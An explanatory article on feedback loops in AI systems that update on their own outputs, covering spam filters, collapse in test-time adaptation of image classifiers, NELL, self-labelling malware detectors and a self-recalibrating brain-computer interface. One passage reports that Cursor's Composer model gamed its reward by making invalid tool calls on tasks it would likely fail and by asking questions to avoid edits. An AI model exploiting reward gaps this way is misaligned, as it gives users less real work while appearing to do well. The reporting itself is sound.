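# Self-reinforcing feedback in AI systems that keep updating on their own judgments

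## What does it mean for a system to learn from its own judgments?

A self-updating AI system keeps changing after its release, based at least partly on its own outputs. It may update the numbers inside its model, the examples it stores or the notes it keeps. Its past decisions, writing and recommendations become part of what it later learns from. This can be effective and save time, since human labels are slow to collect, but it can also make early mistakes last.

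A spam filter is an everyday example of a system that can learn from its own judgments. It normally learns from mail that someone has already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Sorting by hand is tedious, so a user might let the filter sort the mail and then train it on the result. SpamAssassin's *sa-learn*, a manual page for the free mail filter, advises against this. It says that a filter trained this way "reinforces its own decisions" and is safe only if the user keeps correcting its errors. SpamAssassin does not support the method because it worked badly in the developers' experiments.

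Suppose a spam filter has seen the word "invoice" in ten messages, six of them spam, and classifies messages by that word alone. It estimates a 60% chance that the next message containing the word is spam, so it files the message as spam and adds it to its records as a spam message. After ten more such messages, its records show 16 spam messages out of 20, or 80%. After ninety, they show 96 out of 100. The filter's estimate has risen from 60% to 96% without any outside information about whether the new messages were spam. The numbers would have been the same if only a third of them had been.

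### Training, pseudo-labels and entropy

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, usually in many small steps, to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. In the simplest setting, a person has given every example the right answer, called a label.

Models do best on inputs that resemble their training examples. When the inputs they receive in use start to differ, because spammers change their wording or fog settles on a camera, the model faces distribution shift. This is the main reason to let a system learn after release, but the new inputs have no labels. The model can instead create a pseudo-label by assigning a label to an input and then treating that label as correct in training. Repeating this step is called self-training, which is an old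 and standard method. According to scikit-learn's *Semi-supervised learning*, methods of this family improve accuracy only under certain assumptions about how the data are distributed. The invoice filter breaks such an assumption, because its first guess was barely better than a coin toss.

Test-time adaptation, which means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs that it meets in use, often relies on entropy instead. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a filter gives a message the probability p of being spam, the entropy of that prediction, in bits, is

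H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With two classes, entropy peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. It falls to about 0.47 at 0.9, about 0.08 at 0.99, and zero at certainty. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a system can compute the entropy of any prediction and adjust its weights to lower it. This moves a 60% spam prediction towards 100% whether or not the message is spam. Classifier collapse looks much like a filter that calls every message spam with complete certainty, which has the lowest possible entropy but is useless.

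### The general form of the loop

The invoice filter and the entropy-lowering classifier share one structure:

next state = update(current state, data that depend on the current state).

An arrangement of this kind is a closed loop. Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer (2024), in *Reciprocal Learning*, give it an exact form. In round t the algorithm picks the weights θₜ that minimise the average loss on its current training set. The training set itself follows the rule

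Pₜ = f(θₜ₋₁, Pₜ₋₁, nₜ₋₁),

where P is the distribution of the training data, n is the number of examples and f is the procedure that adds or removes examples. In ordinary training P stays put while the weights move. Here both move, and each pushes the other.

Three familiar families of algorithms fit the definition. In self-training, the model predicts the missing labels. In active learning, it picks the examples that a person should label, and in a bandit algorithm, it picks an action and observes only that action's payoff. Only self-training relies on the model for the labels themselves. In the other two, the model chooses which data to collect, but the labels or payoffs come from outside. A closed loop can therefore still take in new ground truth, meaning evidence that the system did not produce.

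Rodemann and colleagues assume that the population behind the data stays fixed. That assumption fails when a prediction changes the people or events it is about. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) covers this wider case, and treats language models that guide the generation and selection of their own training data as another example of this feedback. The state being updated can also include more than weights. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, split the state of a deployed language-model system into its weights and a persistent store of tools, code, memories and structured knowledge. Their update rule takes both parts and everything observed in use so far, and returns new versions of both parts. A chatbot whose weights never change is still a self-updating system if it writes notes and reads them later.

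A system can also learn continually without a feedback loop through its model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) rules out such a loop if each new example joins the training data regardless of what the system decided about it. SpamAssassin's default behaviour nearly meets this criterion. The filter automatically learns from messages that score below 0.1 as legitimate and those that score above 12.0 as spam, and learns nothing from the mail in between. According to SpamAssassin's documentation, the score used for this excludes the learned classifier's output and is based on other rules. A bad rule can still put wrong labels into the classifier's word statistics, but those statistics cannot then strengthen the rule, so the error does not reinforce itself.

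An optional setting restores part of the feedback loop by training the filter only on messages where the learned classifier disagreed with the rules. The classifier's current state then determines which examples are used, although not how they are labeled. Commercial mail servers also offer automatic learning. MDaemon's makers tell administrators to set the thresholds carefully to keep wrongly sorted messages out of the training folders.

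### Where the output comes back in

The label is one of five places where a system's output can re-enter its own learning. Another is the training material. A generative model produces text or images, the same kind of material it learned from, and a developer can train a later model on them. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources of Claude Sonnet 5.5. This loop is slow because it runs from one release to the next. Repeating it many times can cause model collapse, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop.

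The output can also return as a reward, which scores how good an action was without giving the right answer. *TAGR* (2026) describes a system that picks live-stream advertisements on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The system periodically samples suggestions from the current model, and a second learned model estimates how much engagement and revenue each would bring. Those estimates steer further training. Both models learn from the same stream of viewer logs and share their lowest layer of representations, so the judge is not independent of the model it judges. The engineers block the training signal from passing through that layer during scoring to keep the estimates stable.

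In other systems, the output changes the world first. The payments company Stripe uses a fraud filter called Radar, which weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a purchase and, in under 100 milliseconds, allows it, blocks it or sends it for further checks, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. Once Radar blocks a payment, nobody can observe whether it would have been fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes this problem in Stripe's models, which determine actions that change the outcomes engineers would like to use to evaluate them.

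The remaining way for a system to learn from its own judgments is through stored memory. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent (a language model that acts through tools) that computes response times from a company's server logs. An update to the logging software renames a field, and the agent starts to fail. A simple memory scheme records the failure as text so that the agent might find the note next time and work out the right procedure from it. The note, right or wrong, then becomes an input to later work.

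| Where the output re-enters | Example | The machine-made part | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Automatic learning in SpamAssassin | Spam verdicts from the filter's rules | Corrections by users |
| Training text | Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic | Text from other models | Internet text, other datasets, user feedback |
| Reward | Advertisement selection in *TAGR* | Estimated value of the system's own suggestions | Logged behaviour of viewers |
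| Response of the world | Radar, from Stripe | Decisions to block or divert payments | Outcomes of the payments it allowed |
| Stored memory | The log-reading agent of Lin and colleagues | Notes on past failures | Error messages and log data |

### Frozen models and developer-run retraining

Many of the best-known AI models do not learn while in use. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model identifier refers to one fixed snapshot. The company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and a new version gets a new identifier. Changes to the software around the model, such as its safety classifiers and the logic that samples its words, can still cause small differences in behaviour, but these differences do not mean the model has learned.

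A frozen model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but methods that work during use differ in how long their effects last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders these methods by duration. Revised answers disappear when the episode ends. Test-time training of a language model, which changes some of its weights on the text it is processing, has effects that last for a session. The most durable changes are to the harness (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model), which accumulate indefinitely and leave the weights unchanged.

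Retraining by the developer falls between frozen models and systems that update themselves unsupervised. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes a cycle in which signals from use prompt the developer to plan an update, train it, test whether the model has kept its older abilities, and then release the new version or roll back to the old one. Lin and colleagues build a similar check into the update rule. The system proposes a change, the check returns 1 or 0, and if it returns 0, the system stays unchanged.

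How much protection this gives depends on what the check is based on. Tests written by people add new ground truth, whereas a second opinion from the same model may repeat the original error. Chen and colleagues classify systems by who validates a change: a person who reviews each one, a person who audits the results of an automatic signal, or nobody. Nearly all the work in their survey falls in the second group. Retraining and self-updating differ only by degree. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, has weights that stay fixed in use, but its training mix may include both user feedback and machine-made text.

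### Which deployed systems update themselves

Recommenders are the clearest case. *CS3* (2026) describes the routine in one deployed system: it shows an item, waits a set period to see what the user does, trains on the resulting log and periodically copies the new weights to the live service. The practice is widespread. In the recommender behind *Memory Layer* (2026), engineers cut the delay between a training update and its release to the live system from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. Kuaishou's advertising system, which also trains continually, serves more than 400 million people a day. The clicks in these logs are real evidence from outside the system, but they cover only the items that the recommender selected.

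Fraud filters also change quickly, but with more human work between updates. In March 2021 Stripe advertised the ability to retrain its fraud models every day, and about two years later it reported that a redesign had cut training time to under two hours. In the same account, Stripe said its engineers dissected past attacks, met weekly about new ones and tested new input features by hand, so the process is closer to very frequent retraining by a developer than to a filter learning on its own.

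Of the coding assistant makers that have publicly described training on users' reactions, Cursor went furthest. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and two colleagues at Cursor, described the method in March 2026. In each cycle, which took about five hours, the company collected billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version of its Composer model, turned users' responses into rewards, adjusted all the weights and ran a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

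The loop also went wrong twice. Cursor at first discarded examples containing invalid tool calls. The model was therefore never penalised for these calls, and it learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team noticed through monitoring that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward. In both cases the feedback came from real users, but the model's own behaviour determined which of its failures that feedback could penalise. GitHub, by contrast, has improved Copilot's edit-suggestion model through separate releases.

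In chatbots and agents, learning through memory is further along than learning through weight updates. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes a slow loop through the model's weights from a faster one through prompts, memory and tools. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article in the newsletter Gradient Flow, reports that the faster loop is already arriving in products, often with a person approving each change, and counts more than 20 startups built around some version of the loop. The article predicts that routine weight updates will take longer because companies would first need good ways to handle forgetting, poisoned data and rollback. This is a commentator's reading of the market, which is weaker evidence than the engineering accounts from Kuaishou or Cursor.

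European law covers both AI systems that keep learning after deployment and those that don't. Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but need not. For high-risk systems that do continue to learn, the European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or minimize the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and to add safeguards against any loops that remain.

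## How does a classifier ruin itself by training on its own predictions?

Image classifiers make a closed loop easy to observe, because researchers can run a classifier on millions of images without showing it the correct labels, and count its mistakes as it updates. Most of these tests use CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, two sets of photographs degraded in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. CIFAR-10-C has ten classes, such as deer and airplane, and ImageNet-C has 1,000. A classifier trained on clean photographs makes many more mistakes on the degraded ones, and test-time adaptation is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy.

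### One update, step by step

TENT, a widely used method from 2021, works by lowering the entropy of the classifier's predictions. One update goes as follows:

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives, and the classifier gives each image a probability for every class.
2. The program computes the average entropy of those predictions.
3. It works out which small change to the weights would lower that average, and makes the change.
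4. The altered classifier makes predictions for the next batch, which lead to the next change.

Other methods train on pseudo-labels instead, with much the same effect. Take a case with two classes. Let p be the probability of the first class and z = ln(p / (1 − p)) its score, which is positive when the first class is ahead and negative when it is behind. If the score itself were the adjustable number, an entropy-lowering update with step size η would change it by

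η · z · p(1 − p).

This change always has the same sign as z, so it increases the leading class's lead. Training on a pseudo-label also pushes the score towards the leading class.

This would do little harm if it affected only one image, but all images pass through the same weights. A step that makes the classifier more confident that one blurry deer is a horse also shifts its predictions for other blurry deer. This sharing helps while most predictions are right. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) describes two phases. At first, the classifier's internal representations of the test images form tighter clusters, close to those of training images from the same class, and accuracy rises. As the updates continue, the clusters drift away from those of the training images and accuracy falls.

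The early gains are large. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-10-C. At the highest severity of image corruption, a fixed classifier got 56.5% of the images right and TENT got 81.4%. Most of the improvement came from a simpler adjustment that TENT includes, which rescales the signals inside the network to suit the current batch and reached 79.6% on its own. The entropy step, the part that can reinforce its own errors, added less than two percentage points.

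### The averaged teacher

Researchers knew early on that mistakes could build up, and a common defence is to slow down the source of the labels. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, introduced a method called CoTTA that keeps two copies of the classifier. One copy, the teacher, labels the new images. The other, the student, trains on those labels. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

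new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

With β at 0.999, a common setting, one bad batch moves the teacher by only a thousandth of the distance between the two copies. Averaged weights also tend to give more accurate predictions than the latest weights. A lower β lets the teacher adapt faster, but *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that it also risks tying the teacher too closely to a student that has learned from wrong labels.

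*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the averaging delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. After n updates, the original weights make up only βⁿ of the teacher. At β = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest is an average of students that learned from the teacher's labels.

Sójka and colleagues isolated this effect by running CoTTA's training objective on ImageNet-C without the method's other safeguards. The source model was right 18.0% of the time. With an averaged teacher, accuracy rose to 27.3% over one pass through the images but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes. The decline began after the second pass. In another test, which used the full CoTTA method, a teacher that updated more slowly (β = 0.9999) beat a frozen one over 20 passes but had fallen well behind it by the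 100th pass.

### A model with two clusters

In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) replaced the neural network with a classifier simple enough to analyse, so they could work out how small errors can grow into a collapse. They count a classifier as collapsed when it has stopped predicting some classes that still occur. Formally, for some set of classes S, Pr(Y in S) stays above zero while Pr(Ŷ in S) tends to zero, where Y is the true class and Ŷ the predicted one. Sójka and colleagues use a looser test, counting a classifier as collapsed once it is less accurate than its source model.

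The simple classifier takes single numbers as inputs. In the simulated version, half come from a bell curve centred on 0 (class 0) and half from one centred on 2 (class 1), both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier keeps an estimated centre and spread for each class, and it assigns each number to the class under which that number is more likely. It starts with the true values, so the boundary between the classes starts at 1.

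When new numbers get the label 0, the estimated centre of class 0 moves towards their average:

new centre = (1 − α) × old centre + α × average of the numbers labelled 0.

Here α is the weight on new data, so a small α means slow learning. When new numbers get the label 1, the centre of class 0 stays where it is.

Now suppose that some members of class 1 get the label 0, and that the opposite mistake never happens. Let e be the share of numbers labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. (Hoang and colleagues call e the false negative rate, a name that usually means the share of class 1 that gets the label 0.) Every true member of class 0 gets the right label, and these members make up 1 − e of everything labelled 0. If class 0 makes up a share p₀ of the data, then

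share labelled 0 = p₀ / (1 − e).

The numbers labelled 0 now have an average of (1 − e) × 0 + e × 2, or 2e, and the estimated centre of class 0 moves towards that value. With equal classes, the results are:

| Error rate e | Share of data labelled 0 | Value the centre of class 0 moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

At e = 0.5, the classifier ends up labelling every number as class 0, although half the data still belong to class 1. The centre of class 0 settles at 1, the average of all the data.

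Hoang and colleagues prove a theorem about the speed of this movement. Let D be the true distance between the two classes, and let d be the distance from the estimated centre of class 0 to the true centre of class 1. In each step,

change in d ≤ α · p₀ · (D − d / (1 − e)).

When the right-hand side is negative, class 0 is spreading into class 1. Four factors determine it:

- **Update rate (α):** doubling α doubles the speed of the movement.
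- **Error rate (e):** with α = 0.05 and the classes above, d starts at 2. It shrinks by about 0.006 in the first step if e is 0.1, and by about 0.021 if e is 0.3.
- **Class shares (p₀):** collapse is complete when e reaches the share of class 1 in the data. A class that makes up a tenth of the data therefore disappears at an e of only 0.1.
- **Class separation (D):** in the formula, D only sets the scale of the movement. But classes that lie close together are easier to confuse, which raises e.

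The theorem takes the error rates as given, so it does not prove that small errors must grow. If e stayed at 0.1, the centre of class 0 would stop at 0.2 and class 1 would survive. Collapse requires e to keep rising, which can happen because the boundary depends on the estimates. As class 0's centre shifts right and its spread widens, the boundary also moves right, and more of class 1 falls on the wrong side. The formulas exaggerate the shift somewhat, because they treat the mislabelled numbers as typical of class 1, whereas real mistakes tend to lie near the boundary.

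Hoang and colleagues also simulated the process, feeding the classifier 6,000 numbers in batches of ten and flipping 10% of the correct class 1 labels at each step. The error rate kept climbing until the two clusters merged into one. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

The flips all went in one direction, which matters as much as their number. If both classes lost members to each other equally, with e at 0.1 on each side, the centres would move to 0.2 and 1.8 and the boundary would stay at 1. Coherent errors, which push the weights in the same direction, add up, while balanced errors largely cancel.

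### Twenty passes through the same images

Hoang and colleagues then tested whether real image classifiers fail in the same way. One method was RoTTA, which combines an averaged teacher with a small store of recent images, balanced by predicted class. They ran it through all 15 kinds of damage at the highest severity, 20 times in a row, without resetting it. On CIFAR-10-C, each pass contained 150,000 images. Images of the same class tended to arrive together, as they often do in real use.

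| Error rate | No adaptation | Pass 1 | Pass 4 | Pass 7 | Pass 10 | Pass 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 24.6% | 33.6% | 46.2% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 68.3% | 64.5% | 82.7% | 96.6% | 99.6% |

On both collections, RoTTA did worse than no adaptation from the seventh pass onwards. A test that stopped after one pass, as many earlier ones did, would have shown only the benefit. On ImageNet-C, the error rate fell until the third pass. Changing the order of the 15 kinds of damage on each pass did not change the pattern. But the method proposed in the same paper, which holds the classifier closer to its source model, kept its error on CIFAR-10-C between 22% and 25% throughout.

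The failures also looked like those of the two-cluster model. By the last pass on CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labelled almost every animal a deer and almost every vehicle an airplane. Classes that the source model represented similarly were the most likely to merge.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that repeated training on wrong labels raises a classifier's confidence in wrong predictions. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) found an average gap of 73 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a setting where two of three runs collapsed.

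### Why did another test find no collapse?

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha reported a more reassuring result. They ran three methods through 256 consecutive batches from CIFAR-10-C, covering six kinds of damage at the highest severity, and never reset the classifier. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches of other damage in between. The second time, TENT's accuracy was 2 percentage points higher on Gaussian noise, at 76.37%, and 0.15 points higher on motion blur, at 86.67%. The other two methods scored the same both times.

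Only the TENT result provides much evidence about feedback. One of the other methods rescales the network's signals for each batch and carries nothing forward, so it can't accumulate errors. The third, EATA, skips images that seem unreliable or redundant. It apparently skipped so many here that it hardly adapted, since its accuracy across the main tests differed from simple rescaling's by 0.09 points on average.

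The stream was also short. Even at 512 images per batch, the largest size Guha Majumdar and Saha used in any of their tests, 256 batches would contain about 131,000 images. That is less than one pass in the experiment by Hoang and colleagues, where RoTTA still seemed to work well after two passes. Length alone could therefore explain why the two findings differ. But how long a classifier lasts also depends heavily on the data and the method.

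Whether a method collapses can depend on the data. *Variational Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that TENT's error stayed near 20% over a single pass through the 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar collection with 100 classes, it climbed from 37.2% on the first kind to 90.4% on the last. CoTTA's error fell from 40.1% to 33.5% on the same sequence, so TENT's rise was not simply due to later images being harder. TENT likely collapsed because more classes meant more similar pairs to confuse.

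The order of the images matters too. Guha Majumdar and Saha started from the same source model that Hoang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10-C. EATA's error rate was about 20% in Guha Majumdar and Saha's main tests at the highest severity, but 81.6% on the first pass when Hoang and colleagues grouped images by class. Hoang and colleagues attribute the high error to the grouping, since EATA's design assumes that classes arrive well mixed.

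Updating too fast can make a classifier collapse even within one pass. Amar and Lindenbaum ran TENT on ImageNet-C at its tuned step size and got an error rate of 67.5%. At 320 times that step size, all three runs collapsed and the error rate reached 88.3%. Afterwards, the classifier was also wrong on 97.1% of clean images. Few engineers would choose such a large step size, so this result doesn't show that ordinary settings are dangerous. In another test, on a stream dominated by a few classes, two of three runs collapsed at a large step size and none at a small one, although the imbalance was the same.

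A classifier can still fail over a long stream even when it updates slowly and the classes are well mixed. Hoang and colleagues also ran RoTTA on a benchmark in which the damage changes continually and the classes arrive in random order. RoTTA was already doing worse than the source model between updates 6,701 and 13,400, and its error rate later rounded to 100%. Press, Schneider and colleagues built that benchmark for *RDumb* (2023) and found that all but one of the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted.

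## How have self-updating systems fared over months and years of use?

The image tests make thousands of updates in one run over a fixed collection of photographs. Few researchers have followed a self-updating system through months or years of changing data. Three lines of work outside image classification have done so, one on a program that collected facts from the web, one on detectors of malicious Android apps, and one on a brain-computer interface that turns attempted handwriting into text.

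### NELL and the internet cookies

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, is a Carnegie Mellon University program that began collecting facts from the web in January 2010. Its developers gave it a set of categories, such as cities, and relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe how an early version added to them:

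1. Four component programs look for new facts. One learns phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X". The others use lists and tables on web pages, the form of the words themselves, and rules that derive new facts from old ones.
2. An integrator accepts a proposed fact as a "belief" if one component gives it a probability above 90%, or if several components propose it with less confidence. It rejects facts that clash with existing beliefs, such as a city that is also a person.
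3. The components retrain on the enlarged set of beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

The phrase-learning component calculated the probability of a fact as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted phrases that point to it. One phrase gives 50%, and four give 94%, which was enough for the system to accept the fact without support from any other component. The formula treats each phrase as independent evidence, but several phrases can come from the same mistaken belief.

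The best-known failure began with one such belief. According to a New York Times article by Steve Lohr, which the blog Moral Machines (2010) reposted, NELL classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. It had also read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it classified files as a baked good too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called the result an "avalanche of mistakes". The check for clashing beliefs didn't help, because NELL's database apparently lacked the facts about baked goods or the internet that would have exposed the error.

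Carlson and colleagues measured how accuracy changed over the first 67 days, when people did little more than approve the derived rules every ten cycles. Judges checked 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run.

| Cycles | Beliefs added | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

With samples this small, each estimate could be off by up to ten percentage points, but the fall is much larger. Feedback is probably not the only cause. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Never-Ending Learning*, point out that new facts get harder to find as the common ones run out. For the category of emotions, NELL first found "gladness" and "loneliness", and later "incredible lightness" and some phrases that aren't emotions. Accumulated errors added to the fall, because this version of NELL never withdrew a belief it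 had accepted.

Mitchell corrected the cookies error and restarted the learning of baked goods. After that, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, the team spent a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct. Over the first 802 cycles, people flagged 85,088 wrong beliefs, or about 2.4 a month for each category or relation. Project members did most of this work in the first two years, and NELL's website visitors and Twitter followers did most of it later.

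Mitchell and colleagues compared twelve versions of NELL from different points up to November 2016, using about 11,000 facts that people had marked as right or wrong. They scored each version's 1,000 most confident new predictions in 31 categories and relations by mean average precision, which is higher when correct facts rank near the top. The score rose over the years but never exceeded 0.6 on their graph. By July 2017, NELL stored about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence.

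The evaluators left out every fact on which NELL had received feedback, so the rise didn't come only from people deleting wrong answers. But the team had also added new learning tasks over the years and tested the last two versions on newer web pages, so the whole rise can't be attributed to human correction.

Accuracy also remained very uneven across topics. More than 95% of NELL's most confident predictions about rivers were right, compared with well under half of those about machine learning authors. NELL mistook phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", for positions in a sports team, and further updates preserved the error.

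NELL had no easy way to find such an error, because a system that checks itself can detect only whether its beliefs agree. Mitchell and colleagues describe a way to estimate accuracy from agreement, without labeled data. Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will then agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The method works backwards from these agreement rates to the accuracies. In tests on 15 of NELL's categories, a version that relaxed the independence assumption came within one percentage point of the true accuracies, on average. If all three classifiers make the same mistakes, however, they always agree, and the basic formula gives each an accuracy of 100%. As of 2018, the method was not part of the running system.

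### Malware detectors that label their own training data

Malware changes partly because its developers try to evade detection, and experts can label only a fraction of new apps. *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform* (Xu, 2018) introduced DroidEvolver, a detector meant to keep up with these changes without human labels after its initial training. It uses five simple models and compares each model's score for a new app with the scores of recently processed apps. If the score is unusually high or low, DroidEvolver treats that model as out of date for this app. The remaining models vote, and the outdated ones train on the result.

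Xu trained DroidEvolver on apps from 2011 and tested it on apps from the next five years, alongside an existing detector called MaMaDroid. The accuracy by year was:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidEvolver | 95.3% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| MaMaDroid | 80.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

Xu summarised DroidEvolver's decline as 1.68 percentage points a year. That average depends only on the first and last years, so it doesn't reflect the drop to 79.5% in 2014. MaMaDroid is a different kind of detector and started 15 points behind, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the self-labelling helped. The published version, Xu, Li and colleagues' *DroidEvolver* (2019), reported a smaller decline of 1.06% a year, but in F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware that the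 detector catches.

About half the apps in Xu's data were malicious, far more than a detector would normally encounter. In 2021, Kan, Pendlebury and two colleagues re-examined DroidEvolver after correcting for this and other biases. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi write in *ADAPT* (2025) that the detector's performance then dropped suddenly and severely through self-poisoning, the kind of self-reinforcing error that also ruins image classifiers.

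When a malware detector trains on its own labels, the quality of those labels depends on how many of the apps it sees are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a batch of 1,000 apps, half of them malicious, it flags 450 malicious apps and 25 harmless ones, so 95% of its malware labels are right. If only 4% of the apps are malicious, it flags 36 malicious apps and 48 harmless ones, so most of its malware labels are wrong. Its overall accuracy still rises from 92.5% to 94.8%, because it is right more often about harmless apps, which now make up most of the batch.

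Kan and colleagues proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++, which changed how the models vote and how their pseudo-labels enter training. It still deteriorated quickly when it learned only from its own labels. In *MORPH*, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) ran DroidEvolver++ with and without updates on Android apps from 2020 and 2021. Updating lowered its average F1 score by 2.65%.

DroidEvolver++ averaged an F1 score of 23.3% in that test, against 53.8% for MORPH, a neural network that also trains on its own labels. Most of that gap comes from MORPH's stronger model, since self-training raised the neural network's score by only 4.07%. Although MORPH keeps the original human-labelled apps in every update, it still showed slight self-poisoning towards the end.

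ADAPT, a later method from the same research group, also keeps the original labels. Because malware changes faster than harmless apps, it sets a separate confidence threshold for each and adjusts both every month. It also trains on blends of two apps and their labels, which makes the model less overconfident. The table compares F1 scores on two collections of Android apps, Drebin (tested on July 2020 to December 2021) and APIGraph (tested on July 2013 to December 2018).

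| Detector | Drebin | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector without updates | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| DroidEvolver++ | 34.7% | 42.3% |
| Best version of ADAPT | 57.1% | 76.8% |
| Best detector retrained on true labels | 74.6% | 89.0% |

Self-training can help a malware detector over several years, but it doesn't replace true labels. When a new family of malware appears, the detector must label at least some of its members correctly before it can learn from them. If it labels them all as harmless, more training only reinforces the mistake. In the *MORPH* experiments, Alam and colleagues found that human labels for 100 uncertain apps every other month, with self-training in between, worked about as well as human labels every month. *LFreeDA* (2025), a method for Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training because of the risk of self-poisoning.

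### A brain-computer interface that corrects its own text

Electrodes in the brain can pick up signals when a person tries to write, and a program called a decoder turns those signals into letters. The signals change from day to day as electrodes shift and neurons behave differently, so users normally have to stop and copy known sentences to recalibrate the decoder. Fan, Hahn and colleagues tested a way to avoid these interruptions in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023). Their one participant was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury.

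The decoder first gives a probability for each letter. Language models then pick the most plausible sentence, which can correct a misread letter that makes the English unlikely. The corrected sentence becomes the pseudo-label, and the decoder trains on it together with stored recordings from earlier days. This took about nine seconds per sentence.

The participant used the system roughly once a month for 403 days, copying sentences from a screen. In each session, the researchers compared a frozen decoder with one that recalibrated itself. They knew the correct text because the participant was copying it, but they didn't give it to the self-recalibrating decoder. Fan and colleagues later replayed recordings from days 28 to 228, which let them also try recalibrating on the correct text.

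| Recalibration | Words wrong in live use | Words wrong in replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.51% | 23.15% |
| On the corrected text | 6.16% | 3.68% |
| On the true text | Not tested | 2.05% |

With recalibration, the error rate stayed low throughout, even after long breaks between sessions. The language model's corrections contributed most to this. When the decoder trained on its own uncorrected output instead, the share of wrong letters in its raw output rose from 4.80% to 19.22%. Leaving out the stored recordings raised that share only to 6.42%.

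Although the test lasted more than a year, it involved fairly little self-training. In each of the 15 sessions, the decoder recalibrated during two blocks of 10 to 20 sentences, so it learned from at most 600 sentences. The text was also ordinary published English, which suits a language model. A user's own messages might contain more names and unusual phrases. If the language model replaced a rare name with a common word, the decoder would train on the wrong word.

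*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports much heavier use: a man with ALS used a speech and cursor interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, without researchers supervising him, and produced more than 183,000 sentences. This shows that such an interface can stay useful for a long time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of self-recalibration. For cursor control, which produces no sentences for a language model to correct, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) used a hidden Markov model, which infers something unobserved from a series of observations, in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*.

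### How much outside evidence did each system have?

| System | Outside evidence after the start | How often it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| NELL | Errors flagged by people | About 2.4 a month per category or relation |
| DroidEvolver | None | Never |
| Handwriting interface | Corrections by language models trained on other people's text | After every sentence |

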